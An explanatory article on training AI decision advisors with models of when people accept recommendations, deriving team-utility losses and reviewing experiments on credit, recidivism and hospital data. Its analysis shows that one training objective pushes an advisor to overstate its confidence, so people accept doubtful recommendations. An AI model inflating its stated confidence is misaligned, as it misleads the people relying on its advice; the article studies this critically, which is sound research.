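# Training AI advisors with a model of when people accept their recommendations

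## The advisory setting and why acceptance matters

An AI advisor is a model that recommends a decision to a person, who then decides. Pretrial officers in the United States see a risk assessment before they set bail, doctors consult decision-support software, and managers read an algorithm's assessment of a job applicant. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) gives all three as examples of such algorithms. A recommendation has an effect only when the person follows it, but developers mostly train these models as if every recommendation took effect directly.

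The results have been mixed. McLaughlin and Spiess cite a review of 53 articles that report how well people did alone, how well the algorithm did alone, and how well people did with the algorithm's help. People with help came out best in only 16 of them. One response is to teach people to use the advice better. Another is to change the advisor, starting from an acceptance model: a description, which designers may assume or fit to data, of the probability that a person follows a given recommendation. (Some papers speak of adherence, compliance or discretion instead.)

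### A lender that brought back its loan officers

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studied a company in Zhejiang, China, that lends to small businesses. From 2021 to mid-2023, the company's model decided every application by itself. A regulatory cap on interest rates then limited how much more the model could charge riskier borrowers, and it turned away too many applicants, so the company hired loan officers to make the final decisions.

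The model still assesses the application first. It uses more than 20,000 variables to produce a report that recommends approval or denial, with a loan amount, an interest rate and a term. A loan officer receives the report, meets online for about half an hour with the applicant and the customer officer who handled the application, and then decides. The loan officer may depart from the report on any item. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) takes its terms from research on human teams, and in those terms the model's job is advising, which means giving expert support to someone over whom it has no authority.

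The officers often departed from the report. The model had recommended denying 60.9% of a sample of about 18,500 loans that officers approved in 2024. The share among all applications is unknown because the sample excludes those the officers refused. On average, the officers also lent more than the model proposed (about 162,000 yuan rather than 127,000), at a lower interest rate and for eight months longer. It is less clear whether these departures were profitable. Chen and colleagues estimated what each loan would have earned on the model's terms, which requires assumptions about borrowing that never took place. By that estimate, the officers did better on 52% of the loans, but their average profit was lower by about 0.5% of the money lent because a minority of loans went very badly.

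A different lending experiment shows more exactly when overrides help. In Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), the information systems researcher Tian Lu explains that his algorithm was already highly accurate and that following it was usually sensible. Disagreeing with it too much made decisions worse. The gains came from a small set of cases in which evaluators caught a specific mistake, often because the algorithm's stated reasons seemed to contradict one another.

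To judge a new model, a lender in this position needs to know both the model's standalone accuracy and which recommendations the officers will follow. Standalone accuracy is how often the model would be right if its recommendations were always the final decision.

### How advising differs from deferral

Much research on people and models is about a related setting, learning to defer. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) describes it as a setting where the system decides some cases itself and passes the rest to a human expert to decide. The system's answer is final in the cases it keeps, and takes effect without anyone having to accept it. The design problem is choosing which cases to hand over.

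With an advisor, the person decides every case and chooses when to rely on the model. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, distinguish this from deferral, where the system rather than the user starts the handover. *Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet* (2025), a review of 105 studies, makes a similar distinction. Its list of elementary actions separates combining assistance with other information to reach a final decision from settling who is responsible for the task.

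Some advisory designs resemble deferral. An advisor may show its recommendation on some cases and withhold it on others, so the person sometimes works alone. The person still decides every case, however, and may overrule any recommendation shown. *Should I stay or should I show?* (Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues, 2026) studies this arrangement and describes it as allocating information, whereas deferral allocates decisions. Its data also give a reason to withhold advice. When people sorted emails into legitimate and fraudulent, they were right about 79% of the time without a model's prediction and about 76% of the time with it. But on a task with noisy photographs, accuracy rose from 77% to 85% when people saw a short list of likely labels.

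Some systems are hybrids. The system in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) chooses which expert takes a case and what information that expert receives.

### Variants of the setting

People can receive advice before or after forming a view. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) calls these workflows AI-first and human-first. In the studies it reviews, people in AI-first workflows felt more confident and decided faster, while human-first workflows helped reduce reliance on wrong recommendations. One comparison found no significant difference in accuracy.

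The order also determines which kind of effort a designer needs to consider. A person who sees the advice first can accept it and skip the work. The relevant effort is then the verification cost, the time or effort the person spends solving or checking a case instead of accepting the advice. A person who judges first has already done the work. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024) consider this second workflow in *The Value of AI Advice* and mention a commercial tool that advises radiologists on an X-ray after their own initial reading. Here advice can improve a decision only by contradicting it, and the reconciliation cost is the time it takes to resolve the contradiction, even if the radiologist keeps the first reading.

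People also differ in what they do with the advice. A yes-or-no question allows only two outcomes, and many acceptance models treat the response as all or nothing. But the loan officers in Zhejiang also had to decide on an amount, and a person choosing a number can move part of the way towards the advice. Psychologists have studied this partial adjustment extensively. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023) allows for both kinds of response, since the person may ignore the advice, use it as it stands, or integrate it with their own judgment.

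Whether people accept advice can also depend on whether they asked for it. In the email task of Giacchetta and colleagues, participants followed the model's prediction 96% of the time when they had requested it and 85% of the time when a policy displayed it unasked. The photograph task showed no significant difference, so the effect may depend on the task.

Finally, a person may use an advisor once or hundreds of times. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) models repeated use as a cycle in which an input arrives, the AI suggests an action, the person decides, and a reward follows. The rewards let the person learn when to trust the AI. A designer can treat the probability of acceptance as fixed for a single decision, but it changes with experience over a sequence of decisions, and a mistake may make the person less likely to accept later recommendations.

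### What a classifier learns to do

Most of the methods concern classifiers, which are models that take the features of a case, written x, and assign a probability to each possible answer. For a loan, the features might include income and past borrowing, and the answers might be "repays" and "defaults". The classifier predicts the answer with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence. If it gives 0.85 to "repays" and 0.15 to "defaults", it predicts repayment with a confidence of 0.85.

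A classifier is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. A calibrated classifier may still be unable to tell cases apart. If 85% of applicants repay their loans, a classifier that gives every applicant a 0.85 probability of repaying is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help a loan officer identify which applicants will default.

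To train a classifier, developers need a number for how bad each answer was. A loss function ℓ provides it by comparing the model's output with the true answer y. The simplest is the 0-1 loss, which is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. It gives a training procedure little guidance, since a small change in the model's probabilities usually leaves the prediction, and so the loss, where it was. Developers therefore tend to use log-loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the true answer:

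log-loss = −ln(probability of y)

If an applicant repays, a classifier that gave repayment a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.11. At 0.5 the loss is 0.69, and at 0.1 it is 2.30. Confident mistakes produce large losses, which push the probabilities towards the true frequencies.

The usual training objective adds up the loss over all the cases in the training data. Mahmood, Lu and Yin, in *Designing Behavior-Aware AI to Improve the Human-AI Team Performance*, write it in roughly this form, where m is the advisor and θ stands for its adjustable parameters:

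choose θ to minimise Σ ℓ( m(x; θ), y )

The person who will read the advice appears nowhere in this formula.

### Scoring the final decision

Let h(x) be the person's own judgment on the case, and let f be the way in which the person arrives at a final decision from the case, the advice and that judgment. Mahmood and colleagues replace the usual objective with one that scores the final decision:

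choose θ to minimise Σ ℓ( f(x, m(x; θ), h(x)), y )

The difficulty lies in f, because it describes human behaviour and nobody knows it exactly. If the person either accepts the advice or keeps their own judgment, a single probability per case will do. *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (2022) defines it as the probability that the person accepts a recommendation that contradicts their own judgment. With p for that probability, the expected loss on such a case is

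p · ℓ(advice, y) + (1 − p) · ℓ(own judgment, y)

A wrong recommendation has no effect on the decision when p is 0, because the first term vanishes, but it becomes the decision and incurs its full loss when p is 1.

Suppose a loan officer reviews 100 applications. She follows an advisor model's recommendation on 60 of them and ignores it on the other 40, where she gets 36 right by herself. Advisor A is right on 90 of the 100, but all ten of its errors are among the 60 where she follows the advice. Advisor B is right on only 84, but just four of its 16 errors are among those 60. The officer makes 50 + 36 = 86 correct decisions with A and 56 + 36 = 92 with B, so B is the better advisor even though it is less accurate.

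The two objectives conflict in this example only because B had to get worse on some applications to improve on others, as real models often do. A model that was right on all 100 applications would be the best advisor for any officer who follows it at all. The split into 60 and 40 may also change. If the officer follows confident advice and ignores hesitant advice, changing the model changes which cases she ignores, and the designer has to account for that during training.

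Log-loss does not account for such a split. Raising the probability of the true answer from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers the loss by 0.18, while raising it from 0.85 to 0.95 lowers the loss by only 0.11. The same increase in probability therefore reduces the loss more on the doubtful cases, where Bansal and colleagues expect users to distrust the recommendation and do the work themselves.

McLaughlin and Spiess tested the idea on people. They distinguish three objectives. Automation picks the recommendations that would be best if they took effect directly. Triage also lets the algorithm make no recommendation and leave the decision to the person, but still assumes people follow every recommendation they get. The third objective scores the decisions people make after seeing the recommendation, including decisions to override it.

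In their online experiment, 1,083 participants each made 25 hypothetical hiring decisions. They saw the role that an applicant wanted, and the algorithm received the applicant's personality type. Participants could look up which combinations of role and personality type made a good applicant, so they knew that all the applicants for engineering jobs were good. One group received the recommendations that would be most accurate on their own. For another group, the researchers left the engineers out of the calculation, assuming that participants would get those decisions right whatever the recommendation. This changed the recommendation for one of the five personality types, from "hire" to "don't hire".

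Participants made 69.5% of decisions correctly without an algorithm, 76.2% with the most accurate standalone algorithm, and 81.6% with the one that ignored the engineers, even though they overrode that one more often (25.6% of the time, against 19.7% for the most accurate one). The designers had an advantage because they had built the game and knew in advance where people would need no help, which a bank or a hospital has to find out.

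### The working parts

An advisor of this kind needs five things, and each of them can go wrong separately.

- Payoffs put a value on right and wrong final decisions and a price on the person's effort. Together they define team utility: the value of the final decisions after the person has accepted or overridden the advice, minus the cost of the effort.
- The acceptance model can be as simple as one level of confidence above which the person follows the advice. It can also be a function that researchers fit to an individual's past behaviour.
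- A training rule uses the payoffs and the acceptance model to set the advisor's parameters. A display rule leaves the model as it is and determines when its advice appears, or with what stated confidence.
- Data on people have to come from somewhere. Wolczynski and colleagues propose a risk-free trial period in which the expert works with a general-purpose model, while the designers record the expert's own decision, their confidence in it, and whether they accept the advice. No record can show how the same person would have decided the same case both with and without advice, a gap that Giacchetta and colleagues treat as a problem of causal inference.
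- Checks against wrong assumptions are necessary because the behaviour may shift once the advisor changes. McLaughlin and Spiess point out that people read a recommendation in the light of the whole rule behind it: "hire" means little from an algorithm that recommends everybody. Acceptance rates from the old advisor may therefore not hold for the new one.

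## A training loss for people who either accept or solve

In the simplest acceptance model, a person either takes the recommendation as it stands or sets it aside and solves the case alone. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues built a training objective on this model in a 2020 draft, *Optimizing AI for Teamwork*, and published the final version in 2021 as *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* The objective is simple enough to derive in full, and the derivation explains some odd results in the experiments.

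### Payoffs and the acceptance threshold

The advisor gives an answer and a confidence, and the person either accepts the answer or solves the case themselves. A correct final decision earns 1, and a wrong one loses β, which is at least 1. Solving takes effort that accepting doesn't, so it also subtracts a verification cost λ, whether or not the decision is right.

| | Final decision right | Final decision wrong |
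|---|---|---|
| Accept | 1 | −β |
| Solve | 1 − λ | −β − λ |

Setting the reward to 1 and the cost of accepting to zero only fixes the units. Bansal (2021) notes in his dissertation, *Three Maxims for Developing Human-Centered AI for Decision Making*, that a designer can rescale other rewards, or a small cost of accepting, to fit the same table.

Let s be the advisor's stated confidence, and let a be the person's accuracy when solving. If the advisor's answer is right with probability s, accepting is worth on average

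s · 1 + (1 − s) · (−β) = (1 + β)s − β

and solving is worth

a · (1 − λ) + (1 − a) · (−β − λ) = (1 + β)a − β − λ

The person should accept when the first quantity is at least as large as the second. The β on each side cancels, and dividing by 1 + β leaves

s ≥ a − λ/(1 + β)

The right-hand side is the acceptance threshold, c. If solving took no effort, the person would accept only when the advisor's confidence was at least as high as their own accuracy. The effort of solving lowers the threshold, but by less when mistakes carry a larger penalty, because the effort is then smaller relative to 1 + β, the difference in value between a right decision and a wrong one.

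### What the threshold takes for granted

The derivation assumes that the person is rational and always picks the option with the higher expected utility. It also assumes that they read a stated confidence of 0.8 as an 80% chance of being right, and that their accuracy, a, is the same on every case. The last assumption fails for a radiologist who rarely misses a fracture but often misses an early tumour. The person also has to know a to apply the threshold.

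Solving means ignoring the advice altogether, so this setup leaves out people who weigh the recommendation against their own evidence. *AI, Meet Human* (2024), a survey of systems that combine people and models, calls the threshold policy over-simplified. Bansal and colleagues call their setting a first step and suggest an easy extension where the person accepts with some probability below 1 even when the confidence is above the threshold. They also warn that the policy could be dangerous in real use. A person who stops thinking whenever the model is confident will miss the mistakes it makes with high confidence.

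### Two models for the same person

In their main experiments, Bansal and colleagues assumed that the person is always right when solving (a = 1), that a mistake loses as much as a right decision earns (β = 1), and that solving subtracts half a unit from the payoff (λ = 0.5). Solving then yields 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and accepting yields 2s − 1 if the confidence s is accurate. The acceptance threshold is therefore 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75.

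Model A is right on 74% of cases and gives every case a confidence of 0.74. Model B gives 0.95 on half the cases and 0.5 on the other half. Both models are calibrated, so B is right on 95% of the first half and 50% of the second, or 72.5% overall.

A's confidence never reaches 0.75, so the person solves every case and the team utility is 0.50, the same as with no advisor. With B, the person accepts the confident half, which yields 2 × 0.95 − 1 = 0.90 per case, and solves the rest at 0.50, for an average of 0.70. B is the better advisor although its standalone accuracy is lower. If the models acted alone, A would have the higher utility, at 0.48 compared with 0.45 for B.

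In this example, team utility conflicts with accuracy but not with log-loss. Choosing by log-loss would give the right model, since B's average log-loss is 0.45 and A's is 0.57. But a small change would make log-loss favor the wrong one. If B's confident half were right 80% of the time, with a stated confidence of 0.8, B's log-loss would rise to 0.60, worse than A's, while its team utility would be (0.60 + 0.50)/2 = 0.55, still better than A's 0.50. A would have the lower log-loss because it is moderately informative on every case, but moderate information doesn't help this person.

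### From utility to a loss

To train a model on team utility, developers need a utility for each past case, where they know the true answer y. Let m(y) be the probability that the advisor gave to that answer. Bansal and colleagues treat m(y) as the chance that an accepted recommendation is right, which gives

u = (1 + β) · m(y) − β, if s ≥ c

u = (1 + β) · a − β − λ, if s < c

The loss is −u. In the solve region, where the confidence is below c, u is constant because the person ignores the advisor's answer. In the accept region, u rises with the probability the advisor assigns to the true answer. With a = 1, β = 1 and λ = 0.5, u is 0.5 in the solve region and 2m(y) − 1 in the accept region.

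A person who accepts always takes the advisor's top answer, but the formula scores the case as if the person had drawn an answer at random using the advisor's probabilities. If the advisor gives repayment a probability of 0.9 and the applicant repays, the payoff in the table is 1, but u is 0.8. If the applicant defaults, the payoff is −1, but u is −0.8.

Bansal and colleagues therefore report two measures. Expected utility is the average of u, and empirical utility is the average payoff of the final decisions, taken from the payoff table. Model B's 0.70 is its empirical utility. Its expected utility is 0.655, because under the formula for u the confident half of its cases averages 0.81 per case instead of 0.90.

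### Why training pushes confidence towards 1

B could close that gap without changing any of its answers. If it gave a confidence of 1 wherever it now gives 0.95, it would still be wrong in one in twenty of those cases, but u would average 2 × 0.95 − 1 = 0.90 on them, and B's expected utility would rise to 0.70.

The same holds in general. Take a question with two possible answers and a case on which the advisor's top answer is right with true probability q. If the advisor states a confidence s in the accept region, u averages

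q · [(1 + β)s − β] + (1 − q) · [(1 + β)(1 − s) − β] = (1 + β) · [qs + (1 − q)(1 − s)] − β

This is a straight line in s, with slope (1 + β)(2q − 1). The slope is positive whenever q is above one half, so the average keeps rising until s reaches 1, whether q is 0.95 or 0.8. At s = 1 the average is (1 + β)q − β, which is also the true expected payoff from accepting.

Statisticians call the missing property propriety. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if a forecaster can do no better on average than to report what she believes, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. Log-loss is strictly proper. A score that is linear in the stated probability is not proper, as Brehmer and Gneiting (2018) show in *Properization*, because the best report is always 0 or 1. *Robustness and Reliability When Training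 With Noisy Labels* (2021) derives the same contrast for classifiers. Training on mean absolute error, another linear loss, leads to probabilities of 0 or 1, while training on log-loss leads to the true probabilities.

Bansal and colleagues describe their objective differently. They write that expected utility gives a system an incentive to state calibrated confidence, whereas empirical utility doesn't distinguish a hesitant recommendation from a confident one if the person accepts both and both are right. They are correct about empirical utility, but their claim about expected utility doesn't follow, because the reward keeps increasing as stated confidence rises above the true probability.

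Empirical utility is the proper one of the two. If the advisor states q, a person with threshold c makes the best choice between accepting and solving, so no other stated confidence gives a higher average utility. It isn't strictly proper, because any other confidence on the same side of c gives the same average.

The exaggeration does no harm to the person in the derivation. Accepting at a confidence of 1 is worth (1 + β)q − β and solving is worth (1 + β)a − β − λ, so the best unconstrained model gives a confidence of 1 when q is at least c and anything below c otherwise. The person accepts the same cases that they would if the model always stated q. A colleague with a higher threshold would be worse off. With a threshold of 0.9, she would want to solve a case with q = 0.8, but she would see a confidence of 1 and accept.

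### Where team training can help

With a flexible enough model and enough data, training with log-loss produces a model that gives the true probability for every case. If the team objective leads to the same final decisions, it has no advantage over log-loss in that setting. Team training can help only when the model is too simple, or the data too limited, to reach the true probabilities.

Choosing between models A and B is necessary only under such a limit. A model with enough capacity would distinguish the half of the cases on which B is right 95% of the time, so it would not assign them a confidence of 0.74. Bansal and colleagues illustrate the limit with clusters of points that a classifier must separate with one straight line. The most accurate line passes close to one cluster, so confidence there is low and the person has to check those points. A different line misclassifies another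 cluster but puts the first one well inside the region where the person accepts the recommendation. A curved boundary might classify both clusters correctly and with high confidence.

Research on deferral suggests that simpler models gain more from training that accounts for the human's contribution. Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020), in *Learning to Complement Humans*, compared this joint training with training that ignores the human, using networks of different depths. On Galaxy Zoo, a galaxy classification task, joint training cut the loss by 21–73% for one version of their one-layer models and by 10–15% for the two-layer ones. On CAMELYON16, a set of tissue images, it cut the loss by up to 20% with one layer, but by about 2% or not at all with deeper models. They attribute this to the fact that a simple model must make some errors, and joint training influences where those errors fall.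 They add that simple models remain useful because a developer with little data has to restrict capacity to avoid overfitting.

Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*, proved a version of this for deferral. They measured the capacity of a class of models by its VC dimension, d, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For the least favourable data and expert, training the classifier by itself first gives an error rate at least 1/(d + 1) higher than training the whole system together. A straight line in two dimensions has d = 3, so this worst-case gap is at least 0.25. For a linear model with 39 features, d is 40 and the bound falls to about 0.024. The gap on a typical data set may be much smaller.

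Scarce data can favour either approach. In deferral, joint training needs records of what the expert would have decided, and Charusaie and colleagues show that separate training can do better when most cases lack such records. The objective of Bansal and colleagues avoids that problem by reducing the person to a single number, a. A more general reason for caution comes from *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2025), which compares fitting a model to the data before using it to make decisions with training it directly on the quality of those decisions. Direct training does better when the model cannot represent the true pattern, but ordinary fitting can do better when it can nearly do so. *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (2023) proves that when the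 model can represent the pattern exactly and there is enough data, ordinary fitting beats direct training across the whole range of outcomes as well as on average.

### Getting the training to start

In their first attempts, Bansal and colleagues found that the loss stayed constant throughout training. Gradient descent, the usual method, changes a model's parameters in small steps that reduce the loss. A classifier with random initial parameters is unsure about nearly every case, so nearly every case starts in the solve region, where u is flat and small steps don't change the loss. Bansal and colleagues therefore trained a classifier with log-loss first and started from that.

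Even from that starting point, the team loss barely corrects the worst mistakes. A logistic model computes a raw score and converts it into a probability. Under log-loss, the strength of the correction to that score is 1 − m(y), which is 0.99 for a confident mistake that gave the true answer a probability of 0.01. Under the team loss, it is (1 + β) · m(y) · (1 − m(y)), or about 0.02 for the same mistake with β = 1. Mean absolute error has a similar problem. *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reports that training with it is slow because the gradient quickly fades.

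### What the experiments found

The experiments were a starting point for this line of work. They involved no human subjects and instead simulated a person who follows the threshold rule and is always right when solving. Bansal and colleagues call studies with people an important next step. In *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026) group the method with later work as a promising proof of concept that rests on strong assumptions such as rationality.

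Two of the six data sets were synthetic, with 10,000 points and two features each. Scenario1 reproduces the clusters described above, and Moons is a standard test with two classes that a straight line cannot separate. The other four came from fields where models already advise people or where such use is under discussion:

- German has 1,000 applications for credit.
- FICO has 9,861 credit-risk records.
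- Recidivism has 6,172 records for predicting whether someone will reoffend.
- MIMIC has 21,139 hospital stays, with 714 features each, for predicting whether the patient will die in hospital.

Bansal and colleagues trained a linear classifier and a small neural network on each data set, first with log-loss and then with the team objective, and averaged the results over 50 random splits. The linear classifiers' results are below, with the log-loss figure first in each pair.

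| Data set | Accuracy | Expected utility | Empirical utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario1 | 0.858 → 0.693 | 0.524 → 0.626 | 0.593 → 0.654 |
| Moons | 0.885 → 0.865 | 0.687 → 0.766 | 0.790 → 0.784 |
| German | 0.754 → 0.739 | 0.529 → 0.529 | 0.594 → 0.575 |
| FICO | 0.729 → 0.482 | 0.487 → 0.500 | 0.575 → 0.500 |
| Recidivism | 0.669 → 0.499 | 0.485 → 0.500 | 0.520 → 0.500 |
| MIMIC | 0.881 → 0.877 | 0.694 → 0.760 | 0.800 → 0.765 |

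(For Scenario1, the paper's running text gives a final expected utility of 0.606, but its results table implies 0.626.)

Retraining worked as intended on Scenario1. The classifier lost nearly a fifth of its accuracy, mostly on cases that the person would solve anyway, and both expected and empirical utility rose. Elsewhere, the two measures mostly moved in opposite directions. On MIMIC, expected utility rose by 0.066 while empirical utility fell by 0.035. The neural networks showed a similar pattern. Across all twelve comparisons, expected utility rose in ten and empirical utility rose in three, all three on synthetic data. Empirical utility fell on all four real data sets with both kinds of classifier.

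FICO is the strangest case. Accuracy fell by 0.247 and empirical utility by 0.075, while expected utility rose by 0.013. Both utilities ended at 0.500, the value of the person working alone, because the classifier had learned to be uncertain about everything. Bansal and colleagues find this sensible, since the original classifier's expected utility was 0.487 and by that measure the person was better off without it. They take the result as a reason to ask whether some advisors should be used at all. The question is fair, but FICO is a poor example of it. By the payoff table, the team's empirical utility with the original classifier was 0.575, clearly better than the person alone, and retraining removed that gain.

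The linear form of u would account for this. Accepting an honest recommendation with a confidence of 0.8 earns 0.60 on average in the payoff table, more than the 0.50 from solving, but u averages only 0.36 on such cases. For every honest confidence between 0.75 and about 0.85, accepting is better than solving, but u scores it as worse. Training can raise u on these cases by exaggerating the confidence or by pushing it below the threshold. On FICO and Recidivism, it lowered the confidence. The MIMIC result looks like exaggeration, because accepting every recommendation from a classifier with an accuracy of 0.877 would give a team utility of 0.754, close to the 0.765 in the table. If so, the person was accepting doubtful recommendations that they had previously been right to check.

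The derivation also implies that the two measures differ only when the advisor is less than fully certain and the person accepts its recommendation. If training removes these intermediate levels of confidence, the measures should converge. The gap between them shrank in all twelve comparisons, and in eight it ended at 0.005 or less.

### Searching every line

Bansal and colleagues attribute the disagreement to a familiar problem in machine learning, a mismatch between the loss a model trains on and the metric people judge it by. They cite *Addressing the Loss-Metric Mismatch with Adaptive Loss Alignment* (Huang, Zhai and colleagues, 2019), which describes the problem and proposes a method that keeps adjusting the loss during training to bring it closer to the final metric.

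Another possible explanation was that gradient descent had got stuck. To test this, Bansal and colleagues cut each real data set down to its two most informative features and searched exhaustively for the best linear classifier, a procedure that cannot get stuck. The mismatch remained. The classifiers with the highest expected utility beat log-loss on that measure on all six data sets, by 0.016 to 0.121, but their empirical utility was lower on five. On FICO both measures again ended at 0.500. So with a linear classifier, the retreat into uncertainty comes from the objective, not from a failure to optimise it.

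They also searched for the classifier with the highest empirical utility, which shows how much could be gained over log-loss. The gain on new data was 0.068 on Scenario1 and 0.034 on Moons. On the real data sets it was 0.007 for Recidivism and 0.005 for MIMIC, while the result for FICO and German was slightly worse than log-loss, which they attribute to overfitting. Turning a wrong accepted answer into a right one is worth 2 units here, so a gain of 0.007 amounts to three or four more correct decisions in a thousand. That is a small gain, but these were linear classifiers with only two features, and the search covered only one set of costs.

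Such a search is impractical with many features. Gradient descent doesn't work well either, because empirical utility, like the 0-1 loss, changes only in jumps.

### The version with a logarithm

The 2020 draft used a different loss, which avoids the push towards certainty. It adds a constant to u so that the result is never negative, and then takes the negative logarithm. With β as the constant, the loss in the accept region is

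−ln( (1 + β) · m(y) )

which is ordinary log-loss minus a fixed amount. Within that region, the best confidence to state is again the true one.

However, the logarithm moves the boundary between the accept and solve regions. With a = 1, β = 1 and λ = 0.5, the loss for leaving a case to the person is equivalent to a log-loss of 0.29. A calibrated confidence of 0.85 has an average log-loss of 0.42, so training would push that case into the solve region, even though accepting yields 0.70 and solving yields only 0.50. Accepting has the lower loss only when the true probability is above about 0.92, whereas the person's threshold is 0.75. A model trained with this loss is therefore calibrated in the accept region but puts too many cases in the solve region.

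The draft reports mostly small gains in team utility. The largest was 0.165, for the linear classifier on Scenario1. No other gain was above 0.02, and no result fell by more than a rounding error. The starting values, such as 0.58 for FICO and 0.80 for MIMIC, match the empirical utilities in the published paper, so these appear to be gains in empirical utility. In the published paper, Bansal and colleagues mention a loss of the same form only as an early experiment, and report that it improved empirical utility marginally or not at all.

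## How assumed costs change which advisor is best

Model B beat Model A in the earlier example partly because the example assumed a verification cost of λ = 0.5. Other values produce a different winner.

### Varying the cost of solving

If the person is again always right when solving a case (a = 1), and a mistake loses as much as a right decision earns (β = 1), then solving a case is worth 1 − λ and the acceptance threshold is 1 − λ/2. Accepting A's recommendation is worth 0.48 per case. Accepting B's is worth 0.90 per case on the half of cases where B is confident and 0 on the other half, where B is right only half the time.

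With A, the team utility is 1 − λ until λ reaches 0.52. The person then starts accepting all of A's recommendations, and the utility stays at 0.48. With B, the team utility is 1 − λ until λ reaches 0.10, when the person starts accepting the confident half of B's recommendations. It is then (0.90 + 1 − λ)/2 = 0.95 − λ/2 until λ reaches 1, when the person starts accepting B's coin tosses too, and the utility stays at 0.45.

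| λ | Acceptance threshold | Team utility with A | Team utility with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.975 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| 0.94 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 1.20 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.45 |

When λ is below 0.10, the two models tie because the person ignores both. B's lead then grows to 0.21 at λ = 0.52. It shrinks after that because a person with A no longer solves any cases, while a person with B still solves half. The models tie again at λ = 0.94, where 0.95 − λ/2 = 0.48. Above λ = 1, the person accepts every recommendation, so the more accurate model does better.

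A designer who doesn't know λ could sensibly choose B, because choosing B when A is better loses at most 0.03 per case, while choosing A when B is better can lose 0.21.

The other two assumptions, the person's accuracy and the penalty for a mistake, also affect which model is better. With λ back at 0.5, A is better for anyone who is right less than 78% of the time, because solving is then worth so little that the low-confidence half of B's recommendations pulls its average below A's. If the penalty for a mistake is more than nine times the reward for a right decision, even B's confidence of 0.95 is too low for people to accept its recommendation, so the models tie again.

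### The same question on real data

Bansal and colleagues varied the person's accuracy (a) and the penalty for mistakes (β), keeping λ at 0.5. The table shows how much expected utility rose when linear classifiers were trained with their team objective instead of log loss. The first three columns have β = 1 and the last two have a = 1.

| Data set | a = 0.8 | a = 0.9 | a = 1 | β = 3 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
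| FICO | 0.133 | 0.071 | 0.013 | 0.026 | 0.019 |
| German | 0.046 | 0.035 | 0 | 0.057 | 0.118 |
| MIMIC | 0.127 | 0.111 | 0.066 | 0.008 | 0 |
| Moons | 0.162 | 0.139 | 0.079 | 0.065 | 0.085 |
| Recidivism | 0.073 | 0 | 0.015 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| Scenario1 | 0.324 | 0.248 | 0.102 | 0.020 | 0 |

Gains are larger when the person is less accurate. Bansal and colleagues suggest this is because a less accurate person benefits more from advice and accepts it at a lower advisor confidence (0.55 for a = 0.8, compared with 0.75 for a = 1), so the advisor influences more decisions.

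That is plausible, but these are gains in expected utility, the measure that rewards exaggerated confidence. A lower threshold admits more middling recommendations, and training can exaggerate the advisor's confidence in them, so some of the larger gains may not reflect better decisions. Bansal and colleagues don't report the payoffs of the final decisions for these settings.

Costlier mistakes raise the threshold (to about 0.92 at β = 5), so the person accepts the advisor's recommendation in fewer cases. The gains from retraining shrink to almost nothing on MIMIC, Recidivism and Scenario1. On FICO and Moons they fluctuate slightly and end a little higher than at β = 1. They grow steadily only on the German credit data, because the original advisor does increasing damage there and retraining removes most of it. As β rises from 1 to 5, the expected utility of the log-loss classifier on that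 dataset falls from 0.529 to 0.367. Retraining brings it back only to 0.485, below the 0.500 that a person would get working alone. At β = 5, expected utility after retraining exceeds that of a person working alone only on MIMIC and Moons. Bansal and colleagues conclude that when mistakes are very costly and people are accurate, an AI advisor may not be worth having.

### A cost for being contradicted

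All of this assumes that the person's effort goes into solving cases. Wolczynski and colleagues assume the other workflow, in which experts decide first and then see the advice, so only advice that contradicts their decision takes extra effort. Their method, TeamRules, adds a reconciliation cost, α, for each contradiction.

With p again as the probability that the expert accepts a contradicting recommendation, the loss on a case is

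p · (loss of the advice) + (1 − p) · (loss of the expert's own decision) + α, if the two differ

and simply the loss of the expert's own decision if they agree or the advisor stays silent. If a wrong decision costs 1, then α = 0.1 means that ten contradictions cost as much as one wrong decision.

This loss implies a rule for selective advising, which means showing a recommendation only when it is expected to improve the outcome by more than it costs. Suppose that the question has two possible answers and that the advisor disagrees with the expert. Exactly one of them is right. If q is the probability that it's the advisor, silence has an expected loss of q. Speaking up has an expected loss of p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q + α. The second is smaller when

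p(2q − 1) > α

Suppose α is 0.1 and the advisor is 80% likely to be right. If the expert accepts half of such contradictions, the benefit is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, which exceeds α, so the advice is worth giving. If the expert accepts only 15% of them, the benefit falls to 0.15 × 0.6 = 0.09, and the advisor should say nothing. At α = 1 the advisor should never contradict anyone, because the benefit cannot exceed 1.

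An earlier version of the method, in *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings*, withheld any recommendation that the expert was less than 50% likely to accept, which excluded some good advice. For example, if the advisor is 95% likely to be right and the expert accepts 40% of the time, the benefit is 0.36, well above a cost of 0.1.

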